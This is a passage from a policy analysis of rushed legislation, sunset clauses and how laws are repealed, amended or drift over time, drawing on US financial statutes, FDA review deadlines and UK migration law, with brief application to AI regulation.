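The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined regulations under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. The White House office that reviews draft regulations spent an average of 29 days on final rules under the act, compared with 74 days for a typical rule. About a third of the health rules contained errors. Agencies needed 140 pages of further rules to correct the 286 errors, some typographical and others substantive.

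Cato gives no error count for the rules that got the full 74 days, so readers cannot tell whether 286 is unusually high. The health rules were also part of a new and complicated programme, and might have contained many of the same mistakes even with more time.

The Mercatus Center's *Three Facts about Midnight Regulations* offers a better comparison, using "midnight" regulations, which an outgoing US administration finishes between the presidential election and the inauguration. Of 29 major regulations that George W. Bush's administration proposed in 2008, almost a quarter were late and rushed, meaning that officials proposed them after 1 June and finished them in the midnight period. Mercatus researchers gave the economic analysis behind these rules lower scores for thoroughness and transparency than the analysis behind rules finished before the election. One rule required federal contractors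 to check workers' eligibility through a government system called E-Verify. Officials assumed that no contractor would use the system voluntarily, but also claimed that using it would save employers money.

Mercatus also distinguishes rushed rules from those that were only late. Another fifth of the 2008 rules were finished in the midnight period but proposed earlier in the year. Their analysis was slightly better than that of the rushed rules, but still worse than that of the remaining rules. Under Barack Obama, rules that followed an ordinary timetable but were finished after the 2012 election had analysis about as good as rules finished before it. Rules proposed after 1 June 2012 had worse analysis, even though Obama won re-election and there was no midnight period.

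That pattern is consistent with haste itself weakening analysis, and it holds for both parties. But each rushed group contains only about seven rules, and Mercatus staff devised the scoring. The scores also measure the quality of the supporting documents, not how the rules performed.

### Are urgent bills simply harder?

Governments choose which bills to hurry, so comparing fast bills with slow ones can make haste look more or less harmful than it is. A bill that responds to a bank collapse might have turned out badly at any speed, while one that raises a public body's borrowing limit is easy to get right. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that some bills pass rapidly because they are "of no great interest to anybody". If many fast bills are easy to get right, fast bills could look good on average even if haste damages the difficult ones.

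The committee's witnesses had trouble naming fast-tracked laws that had failed. The Law Society called rushed legislation "invariably bad", but its representative could name only one such act that had proved redundant or unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. The law professor John McEldowney conceded that the effect of scrutiny on quality was difficult to prove. Baroness Royall, then Leader of the House of Lords, said that some expedited laws had been very good.

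The dogs act is also an awkward example of haste, because only the Commons rushed it, taking it through every stage in one day. The Lords considered it at the normal pace, which was evidently not enough to fix its problems. Still, that one witness could not think of more cases is weak evidence that few exist. Another professor told the committee that it was "remarkable how little academic work" there was on emergency bills, so apparently nobody had looked systematically.

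When a deadline is imposed from outside and its date is unrelated to how difficult the decision is, the government cannot choose what to hurry. The closest example is American drug approval. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return works to deadlines for its reviews. At first these were 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one.

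Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), using new-drug approvals from 1950 to 2005. Once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. In the original paper, their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The interval is wide because few FDA-approved drugs are withdrawn.

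FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but maintained that approvals just before a deadline carried more risk. The figure of 5.5 predates those corrections, so it is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which Carpenter wrote with Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees of outside experts suggested that this may be because the deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

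Some selection bias remains even here. The deadline is fixed in advance, but the FDA chooses which drugs to approve early. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe drug well before the deadline, while a doubtful one stays under review until the last weeks. The drugs approved just before the deadline may therefore have been riskier from the start. Legislators also do a different job from drug reviewers, who judge a finished product against a set standard.

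Even so, this is the best evidence that a fixed date can lower the quality of a decision. It applies to sunset clauses as well as emergency bills, because an expiry date is also a deadline. Legislators who leave renewal to the final weeks could repeat the haste that the clause was meant to correct.

### A law whose main duty never took effect

The UK's Illegal Migration Act 2023 is a clearer failure than the dogs act. The government introduced the bill on 7 March 2023 to stop people crossing the English Channel in small boats. Its main provision required the home secretary to arrange the removal of almost anyone who arrived this way, without considering their asylum claims in the UK. MPs debated the bill in principle six days after its introduction, then spent two days on the committee stage in the full chamber, without hearing from expert witnesses.

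The Home Office published its impact assessment on 26 June, two months after the Commons had passed the bill. Officials estimated that removing one person to a third country would cost £169,000. They could not predict how many people the law would deter, but calculated that it would have to deter more than a third of arrivals to pay for itself.

The duty also depended on another country agreeing to take the people removed. Many could not be returned to their own countries, so the government planned to send them to Rwanda. On 29 June the Court of Appeal ruled that plan unlawful. The bill became law three weeks later anyway, and in November the Supreme Court upheld the ruling. Ministers never brought the removal duty into force. Other parts of the act took effect and restricted when the government could grant permission to stay, which left tens of thousands of people whom it could neither remove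 nor accept. A new government began deciding their claims again in 2024, and Parliament repealed the duty in 2025.

Haste explains only part of this, because more time helps a legislature find a defect but doesn't make the government willing to fix it. Under a normal timetable, the Commons would have had the cost estimate before it voted. But critics had asked from the start where people would go, and by the final votes ministers had both the cost estimate and the Court of Appeal's judgment. They still wanted the law, and they had the majority to pass it.

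### Slow bills that fail

Congress worked on the Affordable Care Act for most of a year, but the act still contained a phrase that almost made it unworkable. The act offered subsidies to people who bought health insurance through an exchange, or marketplace, "established by the State". The federal government ran the exchange in most states. Read literally, the act gave people in those states no subsidy.

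The phrase survived because the bill's last steps were hurried. Normally the two chambers would have negotiated a joint text and could have tidied up the drafting as they did so. In January 2010 the Democrats lost the Senate seat they needed to pass such a text, so the House adopted the Senate's version and Congress made only limited changes through a separate budget bill. A congressional aide, quoted by Lewallen, called the resulting lawsuit "a product of the rushed way a law was passed".

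The tax authority interpreted the phrase to include federal exchanges, and the Supreme Court upheld the subsidies in 2015. But according to Osofsky (2020), in *Agency Legislative Fixes*, American courts have stubbornly resisted repairing Congress's errors, and agencies have fixed them themselves. Officials may therefore quietly work around a defect, so that it never leads to an amendment or a lost court case.

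So the total time a bill takes is a poor guide to how carefully anyone has read it. A legislature could consult on an AI bill for a year and then rewrite its definition of a reportable incident in the final week. The new definition would get about as much scrutiny as a clause in an emergency bill.

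## Financial laws passed after crashes

American law professors have argued about hurried laws for two decades, mostly using two financial statutes as examples. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 after the banking crisis of 2008. Some of these professors think that mistakes in such laws persist because statutes are so hard for Congress to change, in which case an expiry date would help. Others think that the industry weakens good rules once the public stops paying attention, in which case an expiry date would do harm.

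### Romano's Iron Law

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, holds that bad rules stick. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, describes a sequence that major American financial laws follow so regularly that it amounts to an "Iron Law":

1. A crisis forces Congress to act before anybody knows what caused it. Journalists and voters demand a response, and a legislator who wants re-election finds it easier to defend doing something than waiting.
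2. Legislators have no time to design a solution, so they adopt ready-made proposals that advocates have been promoting for other purposes.
3. The law contains mistakes, partly because the proposals do not fit the problem and partly because financial firms react to new rules in ways that nobody can predict.
4. The mistakes remain, because a correction normally has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, and opponents can block it at each point.

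In Australia, for example, ministers might copy the existing reporting rules for data breaches, which would not fit an AI agent that misbehaves without leaking data.

To support the last step, Romano notes that Congress took 11 years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law against foreign bribery. Congress also took decades to repeal a 1933 rule separating commercial from investment banking, despite what Romano considers a substantial consensus that the rule was flawed.

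Haste is only part of this explanation. Central bankers started work on Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, in 1998 and approved it in 2004. They had expertise, time and little press attention, yet Romano argues that the Basel rules encouraged banks everywhere to hold mortgage securities, the assets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. If that is right, a slower Congress would have made serious mistakes too, and its ability to correct them would matter more than how long it deliberated.

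Romano therefore proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts them. With only an expiry date, Congress could renew a law without examining it, so the statute should also set up a dedicated review and name its criteria in advance. For Dodd-Frank, the criteria might be whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit.

A panel of independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president and given its own budget, would apply the criteria and recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the responsible committees did nothing, the recommendation would automatically go to a vote of the full chamber. Limits on debate would stop a minority of senators from killing a law by delay. Romano also wants agencies to grant more waivers, so they can test different rules on a small scale and compare the results.

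Congress has seldom wanted sunset clauses in financial laws. Romano argues that this is because an expiry date gives a future Congress control over a law's content, and because legislators whose names are on a statute feel insulted by the suggestion that it should be reviewed.

### Five weeks after WorldCom

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and congressional committees held hearings that winter. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2002. The Senate had not yet voted on its own, stronger version when WorldCom revealed on 25 June that it had misstated nearly $4 billion of expenses. The Senate then passed its bill 97–0 on 15 July, and both chambers approved a joint text ten days later. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July, only five weeks after WorldCom's announcement, though Congress had worked on the subject for most of eight months.

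Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of the act's mandates:

- independent audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's accounts)
- limits on the other services that auditors may sell to their clients
- a ban on company loans to executives
- certification of the accounts by executives

Advocates had been promoting such measures for some time. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005), a condensed version of the article, reports that no study had found a link between independent audit committees and company performance. That is weak evidence against the mandate for independent committees, which was meant to prevent false accounts rather than raise profits. But Romano also finds little research supporting the claim that the mandates would reduce audit failures.

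The most disputed provision, section 404, also had an earlier source, a 1991 law on banks. Since 1977, public companies had needed internal controls, the checks that stop employees from stealing or falsifying records. Section 404 made managers report on whether their controls worked, and made an outside auditor attest to the report. According to Romano, nobody analysed whether a procedure for bank examinations would suit public companies of every type and size.

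A ready-made proposal can still be a good one. A 2010 study found that after the bank rules took effect, the money banks set aside for bad loans matched their later losses more closely, though the study came out too late for Congress to have relied on it. Taub (2014) argues in *Regulating in the Light* that anyone worried about rushed laws should welcome proposals that people have debated for years.

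Other scholars reject Romano's reading of the act more fully. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, dispute that Congress did substantial harm by legislating in haste. They also object that Romano, who faults Congress for acting without evidence, has no empirical evidence that sunset reviews do more good than harm. Romano replies that studies of American states' sunset reviews are few and mostly qualitative, but positive. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the act "suffered from uneven craftsmanship" and did not get the usual vetting, but thinks it improved how companies govern themselves.

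### What section 404 cost and achieved

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, is the best summary of the evidence. Before section 404 took effect, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, estimated that a company's own work on the report would cost $91,000. It had too little information to estimate the auditor's fee. In the first year, the 1,000 largest companies spent an average of $5.9 million each.

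Costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year, and by roughly another quarter after regulators relaxed the audit standard in 2007. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion paid an average of $350,000 for the auditor's attestation, about 30% of their audit fees.

These are survey figures, and audit fees had been rising before the act. Peter Iliev's 2010 study, which Coates and Srinivasan describe, gives better evidence of what section 404 caused. Companies with less than $75 million of shares on the market did not have to comply with it at first. Companies just above that threshold resemble those just below it in most other ways, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to section 404. Iliev found that it raised audit fees in 2004 by 86%. For the average company in this range, worth about $135 million, that came to $528,000, or 0.4% of its market value. The result applies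 only to small companies in the first year, when the audit standard was at its strictest.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, confirmed in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that larger companies pay more in total but less in proportion to their size. In its sample of 96 companies, those that needed an attestation had compliance costs 19% higher than those that were exempt. Arcutis, a drug company, told a House hearing that it had spent $11 million on the attestation requirement so far and that its auditor's fees had roughly doubled, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*.

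Company size explains some of the audit burden that critics blame on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported early GAO figures showing that the smallest public companies paid $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. The smallest companies did not yet have to comply with section 404, so its attestation requirement can't explain most of that gap.

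On the benefits, Iliev found that companies just above the line reported their profits more cautiously than those just below it. Investors also used the new reports, and share prices fell by about 1% when a company disclosed a serious weakness in its controls. But the reports missed many problems. Only 32% of the companies that later had to make a material correction to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand. Cunningham (2025) testified to the House that a company can have strong controls and still publish false accounts.

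The GAO also looked at 100 companies that corrected their accounts in 2022 and 2023. It found ineffective controls and material weaknesses at 73% of the companies exempt from attestation and 59% of the others. Attestation may have helped, but exempt companies are smaller and may have weaker controls anyway. The GAO warns that its sample does not represent companies in general.

Some of the feared side effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had other causes. The number of small companies joining the stock market dropped in 2001, before the act passed. Investment fell similarly among small companies that had to comply with section 404 and those that did not.

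In a large SEC survey taken around the end of 2008, 19% of managers saw a net benefit from section 404 after the 2007 changes, and another 20% said costs and benefits were equal.

Coates and Srinivasan conclude that nobody can say whether Sarbanes-Oxley did more good than harm. Researchers can add up auditors' bills, but they cannot easily count the frauds that would have happened without the law. This is a problem for Romano's remedy. A panel reviewing the act in 2007 would have had about three years of cost figures, and much less evidence on benefits than the 120 studies Coates and Srinivasan reviewed, which still did not settle the question. Unless its criteria allowed for this imbalance, the panel would probably have underrated the law.

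### Who corrected section 404

Romano says it took eight years and an act of Congress to give the smallest companies relief. John Coffee, a Columbia law professor and Romano's main opponent, says the correction came quickly. Both are partly right. The SEC repeatedly postponed the attestation requirement for companies below the $75 million line, until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. These companies never had to pay for an attestation, but they spent years not knowing whether they would.

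The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the auditors' regulator that the act had created, eased the burden on larger companies in 2007 by replacing its strict 2004 standard with a looser one. Coates and Srinivasan regard this flexibility as part of Congress's design. Romano replies that regulators acted largely because Congress was threatening to, and that an agency left to itself tends to defend its own rules.

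Congress loosened the requirement further in 2012, when it gave most newly listed companies up to five years before they need an attestation. The House Subcommittee on Capital Markets' *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025) records a hearing on a draft bill to change the size thresholds again. The SEC has since proposed exempting about 60% of the companies that still need an attestation, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. The centre opposes the exemptions and represents auditors, who earn fees from attestations.

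### Dodd-Frank and its 398 rules

Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long, compared with 66 for Sarbanes-Oxley, but it still left much of its content to agencies. Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014) counts 398 rules that the act required agencies to write. After one year, agencies had missed 104 deadlines. After four years, all 280 of the act's deadlines had passed, and agencies had missed 45% of them. They had finished 52% of the rules and had not yet proposed 24%.

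Delegation could make up for haste, since agencies have experts and can collect the information that Congress lacked. Romano doubts that Congress had this in mind, because the timetable was too short for it. One of the few rules with a long history would have let shareholders nominate directors on a company's own ballot. The SEC had worked on the idea for more than a decade, but an appeals court struck the rule down in 2011 for inadequate cost-benefit analysis. Romano suspects that delegation mainly lets legislators take credit for acting and blame an agency if the results are bad.

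The missed deadlines have two possible explanations. Romano infers that Congress asked for rules that nobody could write sensibly. Taub blames the industry for delaying and weakening the rules, and notes that one new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was quite successful in meeting its deadlines. Its record suggests at least some of Congress's demands were workable, although the bureau's rules may have been easier to write than those on derivatives or bank trading.

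Taub also disputes that Congress knew too little about the crisis when it passed the act. By the time President Barack Obama signed it in July 2010, nearly two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, more than 100 books about the crisis had appeared. The official inquiry had not yet published its report, but it had been holding hearings since January. It was widely known that banks had borrowed too much and relied on loans that lenders could withdraw overnight.

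The act's best-known omission is that it did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that taxpayers had rescued. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) attributes this to a large majority in Congress that wanted mortgages to stay easy to get. The omission therefore had little to do with ignorance either, and more time would not have changed what that majority wanted.

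In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low and the new one may be too high. Roberts notes that the relief passed with bipartisan support and covered banks such as Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 and set off runs on other banks. Its failure supports Coffee's worry about the new threshold but doesn't prove that the old rules would have saved it.

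### The case against expiry dates

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) accepts that crises produce flawed financial laws but argues that reform can pass only during a crisis. The argument relies on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. A bank that stands to lose millions from a rule will pay lobbyists to fight it for years, while each of the millions of people who would benefit from a safer banking system gains too little to do the same. A crisis briefly reverses this imbalance, because angry voters give ambitious politicians a reason to organise them. When the anger fades, the industry regains its advantage. Agencies write weaker rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress cuts the statute itself.

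Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it back to the British stock market crash of 1720. The American securities and banking laws of the 1930s lasted largely unchanged for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank did so for only a few years. Coffee suggests one reason is that the public of the 1930s had clear villains, while few people understand or care how much capital a bank should hold. Even investors' usual advocates may side with banks, because safer lending can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

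Coffee argues that under a sunset clause, a law's supporters "would have to win twice", the second time without a crisis, when reform is weakest. Coffee also calls sunsets one-sided, because they would apply to new regulation but not to laws that repeal it. Congress could remove that objection by putting expiry dates on deregulation too, such as its 2018 easing of bank rules.

Romano answers that labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are organised and lobby for the public all the time, and that businesses often disagree with each other. A sunset review would take place in open hearings, where the industry would find it harder to get its way than in private meetings with an agency. Romano also accuses Coffee of inconsistency, because if business has captured the agencies, they can't be relied on to repair bad laws.

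That last argument is weaker than it looks. An industry lobbies against rules that cost it money, whether or not they are mistakes, so the same pressure can remove a law's useful parts along with its flaws. The point about unions and pension funds is stronger, but it applies less to bank safety, where Coffee says nobody has a strong interest in defending the rules. Taub reports that some new groups, such as Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, did take up that cause after 2008, but they didn't stop the 2018 amendment.

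Romano's five-year sunset would have affected the two statutes differently. Sarbanes-Oxley would have come up for renewal in 2007. It had passed almost unanimously, and its costliest provision plainly needed adjusting, so Congress might well have renewed it with an exemption for small companies, three years before it actually created one. Dodd-Frank would have come up in July 2015, probably with many rules still unfinished. By then Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against it, controlled both chambers. They could have let it expire by not renewing it, and Obama could not have used his veto to stop them, as he could with a repeal.

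Romano says Congress could deal with unfinished rules by postponing their review. Romano also expects that companies would fight each rule less fiercely if they knew they could contest it again later. Under Coffee's theory, they would just save their effort for the renewal vote.

### Hearings instead of expiry

Taub proposes keeping the law in force and requiring Congress to hold public "sunlight hearings" every five or six years after a major financial crisis. Industry could ask for changes at these hearings, and the groups that had pushed for the reform could show where agencies had failed to carry it out. Taub expects this to expose concessions that companies now win in private. Taub also shares Gersen's worry that legislators take less care over temporary laws.

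Such hearings are a mandated review, so Congress could hold them and then do nothing. Romano's panel would at least force a vote. An older proposal by Stephen Breyer, made before he joined the Supreme Court, would require Congress to vote on a review's recommendation but keep the existing programme if Congress did not adopt it. Breyer rejected expiry because a minority in Congress could use it to destroy a programme that most members supported. His version prevents this but lacks the pressure of a deadline.

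### Which predictions came true

The record supports Romano's claim that a rushed statute can impose a rule that fits poorly, since even Coffee agrees that section 404 cost small companies too much. It also supports the claim that Congress is slow to amend such laws, because the main statutory corrections to both acts took eight years.

The wider claim that financial laws come from crises and ready-made proposals is less well supported. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, observes that supporters of reform often accept the link with crises as readily as critics do. But *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examined seven major statutes from 1913 to 2020 and found that close elections and a large bank merger had prompted some of them. Advocates' proposals also rarely became law without substantial changes.

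Coffee's prediction that post-crash laws erode fits Dodd-Frank well, at least up to 2018. By then regulators had loosened the limits on banks trading for their own profit and had still not adopted the planned rules on bankers' bonuses. The prediction fits Sarbanes-Oxley less well. Coates and Srinivasan found the act almost intact after more than ten years, except for section 404, where early changes removed costs that both sides considered excessive. Coffee's claim that flaws disappear quickly is also doubtful, because larger companies waited about three years for a cheaper audit standard.

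Any judgment of either act is uncertain because nobody can observe the law Congress would have passed without the rush. Sarbanes-Oxley applied to every large public company at once, so researchers had no similar group to compare them with. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2025) also finds that crisis-driven financial laws tend to come from Congresses with more liberal members and from periods of heavy media attention. Their greater regulatory impact might therefore reflect the makeup of Congress rather than the speed of passage.

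Foreign versions of Sarbanes-Oxley partly substitute for the missing comparison. Japan and the European Union adopted theirs in 2006, so they had four more years to deliberate and could consult early American cost figures. Japan copied the requirement for an auditor's attestation. European countries such as the United Kingdom and the Netherlands required executives to certify their accounts but did not require the attestation.

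## How long laws last and what gets them changed

Romano and Coffee disagree about whether flawed laws persist, but both argue mainly from a few financial statutes. Political scientists have tracked much larger sets of American laws for decades after they passed. Their results suggest that the timing of repeals depends more on which party has won power than on which laws are defective. But these studies don't record which laws were initially flawed, so they offer only indirect evidence on how often legislatures fix their mistakes.

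### Measuring a law's survival

The average time between passage and repeal understates how long laws last, because it leaves out the many laws that have not been repealed.

Researchers instead use survival analysis, a method that epidemiologists often use to study how long patients live with a disease. For each period, they take the laws that have lasted until then and calculate the share that the legislature changes. That share is called the hazard. Suppose that a parliament passes 100 laws, repeals five in the first year and repeals 19 in the second. The hazard is 5% in the first year and 20% in the second, because only 95 laws were left by then. The share of laws that survive both years is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. In general, if h₁ is the hazard in the first period, h₂ in the next and so on, the share surviving n periods is:

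S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

A law still in force counts as having survived every period so far, so researchers don't have to guess when it will end. They can then estimate which circumstances raise or lower the hazard, which is the chance that a surviving law is repealed in a given period. A circumstance that lowers the hazard by 25%, for example, reduces a 12% chance of repeal to 9%.

### Repeals follow elections

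Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, took a standard list of landmark American laws from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed at least one provision of each. Ragusa reports in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) that the risk of such a repeal rises for about ten years and then declines steadily. Good Authority, a political science site, puts the peak risk at about 13% per two-year Congress and the risk after 40 years at perhaps 3%.

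These figures are low. Even if the risk were 13% in each of the first five Congresses, half of all landmark laws would reach ten years without losing a provision. The true share should be higher, since the risk starts below 13%. In the illustrative model above, acting now was better than waiting only if the legislature corrected more than 83% of flawed laws after two years. Repeal is far too rare to reach that rate alone, so most corrections would have to come from amendments, which are much more common.

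The risk also rises with the size of the law. Ragusa estimated in 2010 that Congress had at least a 52% chance of repealing some part of the Affordable Care Act in its next term, mostly because the act had roughly 1,300 provisions. Some Democrats already wanted to repeal one of them, which required businesses to file tax forms for any supplier they paid more than $600. In Ragusa's measure, repealing a single provision like this counts the same as repealing the whole law.

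According to LegBranch, the hazard of a law being changed is 25% lower when different parties share control of the government, and 20% lower when the party that passed the law still holds at least one chamber.

Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later searched newspapers and reference works for major repeals between 1877 and 2012. Their paper, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counts 89, or about two every three years. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) reports that repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. The two conditions reinforce each other. According to the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in Republican unity when the party took over Congress in 1995 would have roughly tripled the chance of a repeal. Greater unity made no difference for a party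 that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

The 1933 law separating commercial from investment banking was one of those repealed in the years after 1995. Romano treats its long survival as evidence that Congress is slow to fix mistakes. Ragusa and Birkhead's results suggest that the timing of its repeal had more to do with the Republican victory than with any new understanding of banking.

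Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, goes further and finds "little evidence that repeals are explained by genuine problem-solving efforts". Ragusa gives several reasons why a defective law can survive:

- A repeal offers less room for bargaining than a new law, because the only alternative on offer is the situation before the law passed.
- People and companies that benefit from a law will fight to keep it, while the gains from repeal are often spread thinly across the public.
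- The party that passed the law will defend it even if repeal would fix a real defect, because a repeal gives its rival a victory.

Ragusa and Birkhead also classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. They found that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills, even after accounting for other differences between the bills. In 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency and had campaigned against the Affordable Care Act for years, but they failed to repeal it and only cut the penalty for not having insurance to $0.

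### Amendments follow a different pattern

Legislatures usually repair laws by amending them. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress soon amends some significant laws and leaves others alone. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones, which could entrench the policies they wanted. The chance of an amendment also depended on later political conditions, what the courts did and features of the law itself.

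A report on their follow-up project in Grantome, a database of research grants, also finds that Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government. But Ragusa found that such laws last longer before being repealed, at least over a long enough period. Both findings can be true, because a compromise may give neither party much reason to repeal it, while its awkward wording gives both reasons to amend it.

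This result is worrying because Lewallen found that Senate committees made more errors when one party controlled both chambers. Unified majorities may make more mistakes and also write laws that later Congresses are less likely to amend. But Lewallen counted errors in committee reports, not in laws, and laws written by a unified majority may go unamended because they need less repair.

None of these American studies reports the speed of a law's passage as a cause of its repeal or amendment, so they can't show whether hurried laws are more or less durable than others. But Brenner and Fazekas measured how long bills spent in parliament in four European countries, and found opposite results in Italy and Hungary.

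### Do laws get harder to change with age?

Ragusa attributes the falling risk of repeal after ten years to entrenchment, in which people come to rely on a law and organise to defend it. If that is right, a legislature that passes a flawed AI law has about a decade before repeal becomes much harder.

But the average risk of repeal can fall even if no law becomes harder to repeal. Suppose that half of all laws are fragile, with a 20% chance of repeal in each Congress, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. At first the average risk is 11%. After 40 years nearly all the fragile laws have been repealed, and the average risk among the surviving laws is about 2%. This drop is close to the one in Ragusa's data, although the example can't explain why the risk rises in the first ten years.

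A theory of how politicians learn may explain the rise. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2018) models the decision to close a government agency, which is costly and hard to reverse. In the model, politicians close an agency only after learning something about it, so the risk of closure doesn't simply fall with age, contrary to an old rule of thumb about bureaucracies. The same reasoning could apply to laws, since a new statute has no record to judge.

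*How long do policy changes matter*, a study of referendums in US states since 1900, gives better evidence that passing a law has lasting effects. It compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed, by margins of up to 2.5 percentage points. Chance plays a large part in such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the defeated measures passed within a few years or decades, but few passed after that.

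In the illustrative model, waiting can beat passing a law that does more good than harm only if correcting a flawed law is harder than passing a new one. After a century, voters or legislators had removed about one in five of the policies that narrowly passed, while nearly two in five of the defeated ones were in force. This slightly favours waiting, but many of the surviving policies may have needed no correction. The century-long comparison also relies on votes held before about 1925, and on simple yes-or-no questions rather than long statutes.

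### Laws that change without an amendment

A law can also stop working without being amended. Political scientists use the term "policy drift" for cases where a law's text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. For example, if a legislature set a fine of $10,000 in 1980 and never raised it, inflation has since made breaking the law much cheaper.

AI laws could drift much faster. Some have rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a company could match a model that was at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, and the law would not apply to the new model. Cheaper chips might also lead companies to train some fairly harmless models with enough computation to exceed the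 threshold. The law would then cover the wrong systems, but a study of repeals and amendments would still count it as having survived.

Drift therefore matters more than repeal when technology moves fast. In Ragusa's data, the risk of repeal peaks after about ten years, but the length of the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete roughly tripled in the year before February 2026. A law based on one year's agents could be out of date long before its opponents had a realistic chance to repeal it.

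Drift also gives an advantage to those who benefit from an outdated law. A company needs a majority in parliament to repeal a reporting duty. But if new products have already taken most of its business outside the law's definitions, it only needs to stop parliament from updating the definitions. In the United States, the same obstacles that make a good law hard to repeal make an outdated one hard to revise.

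Agencies sometimes respond by applying old laws to new problems. Adler and Walker (2020) object to this on democratic grounds in *Delegation and Time*. An agency may use broad powers decades after Congress granted them, for something that the original legislators never considered and the current ones would not approve. Courts may also refuse to defer to an agency's reading of the law. In the 2015 case on health insurance subsidies, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the tax authority on a question of such "economic and political significance", although it reached the same result.

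Congress has quicker ways to intervene, but they are better at blocking agency action than at updating the law. Under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in both chambers can cancel a recent agency rule if the president agrees. Congress used it to cancel 14 major rules from the end of the Obama administration. Congress can also attach conditions to an agency's budget, but Adler and Walker point out that these can block an agency from acting more easily than they can update its powers.

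### The case for regular reauthorization

Adler and Walker want Congress to return to reauthorizing regulatory statutes at regular intervals. Congress would authorize a programme for a limited time, then review the agency's work and decide whether to renew or revise its powers. Current legislators would have to take responsibility for the policy and could update old definitions before an agency had to stretch them.

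For some statutes, Adler and Walker would add a sunset clause or a "hammer", which makes inaction unattractive enough to bring legislators back to the subject. They accept that compulsory reauthorization may do more harm than good in other areas. Their earlier draft (2019) examines eight existing cases, including the Federal Aviation Administration, farm policy, pipeline safety and the fees drug companies pay to the FDA.

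Their proposal addresses drift by putting an old law back on the agenda even when no crisis or election does. But it depends on legislators doing the work when the date arrives, and Congress often does not.

### Why an expired authorization changes so little

In the United States, one law may create an agency and define its powers, while another provision, called an authorization of appropriations, sets out how much money Congress expects to give it. These authorizations often have an end date. The money itself comes from appropriations, which are separate spending laws.

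The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began. Congress still provided $494 billion for activities linked to 512 of them. Another 308 were due to expire by the end of that fiscal year. The Congressional Budget Office (2023) had earlier counted 1,108 expired authorizations, with $510 billion linked to 428 of them. The number of expired authorizations grew by about 30% in three years, but the funding linked to them barely changed.

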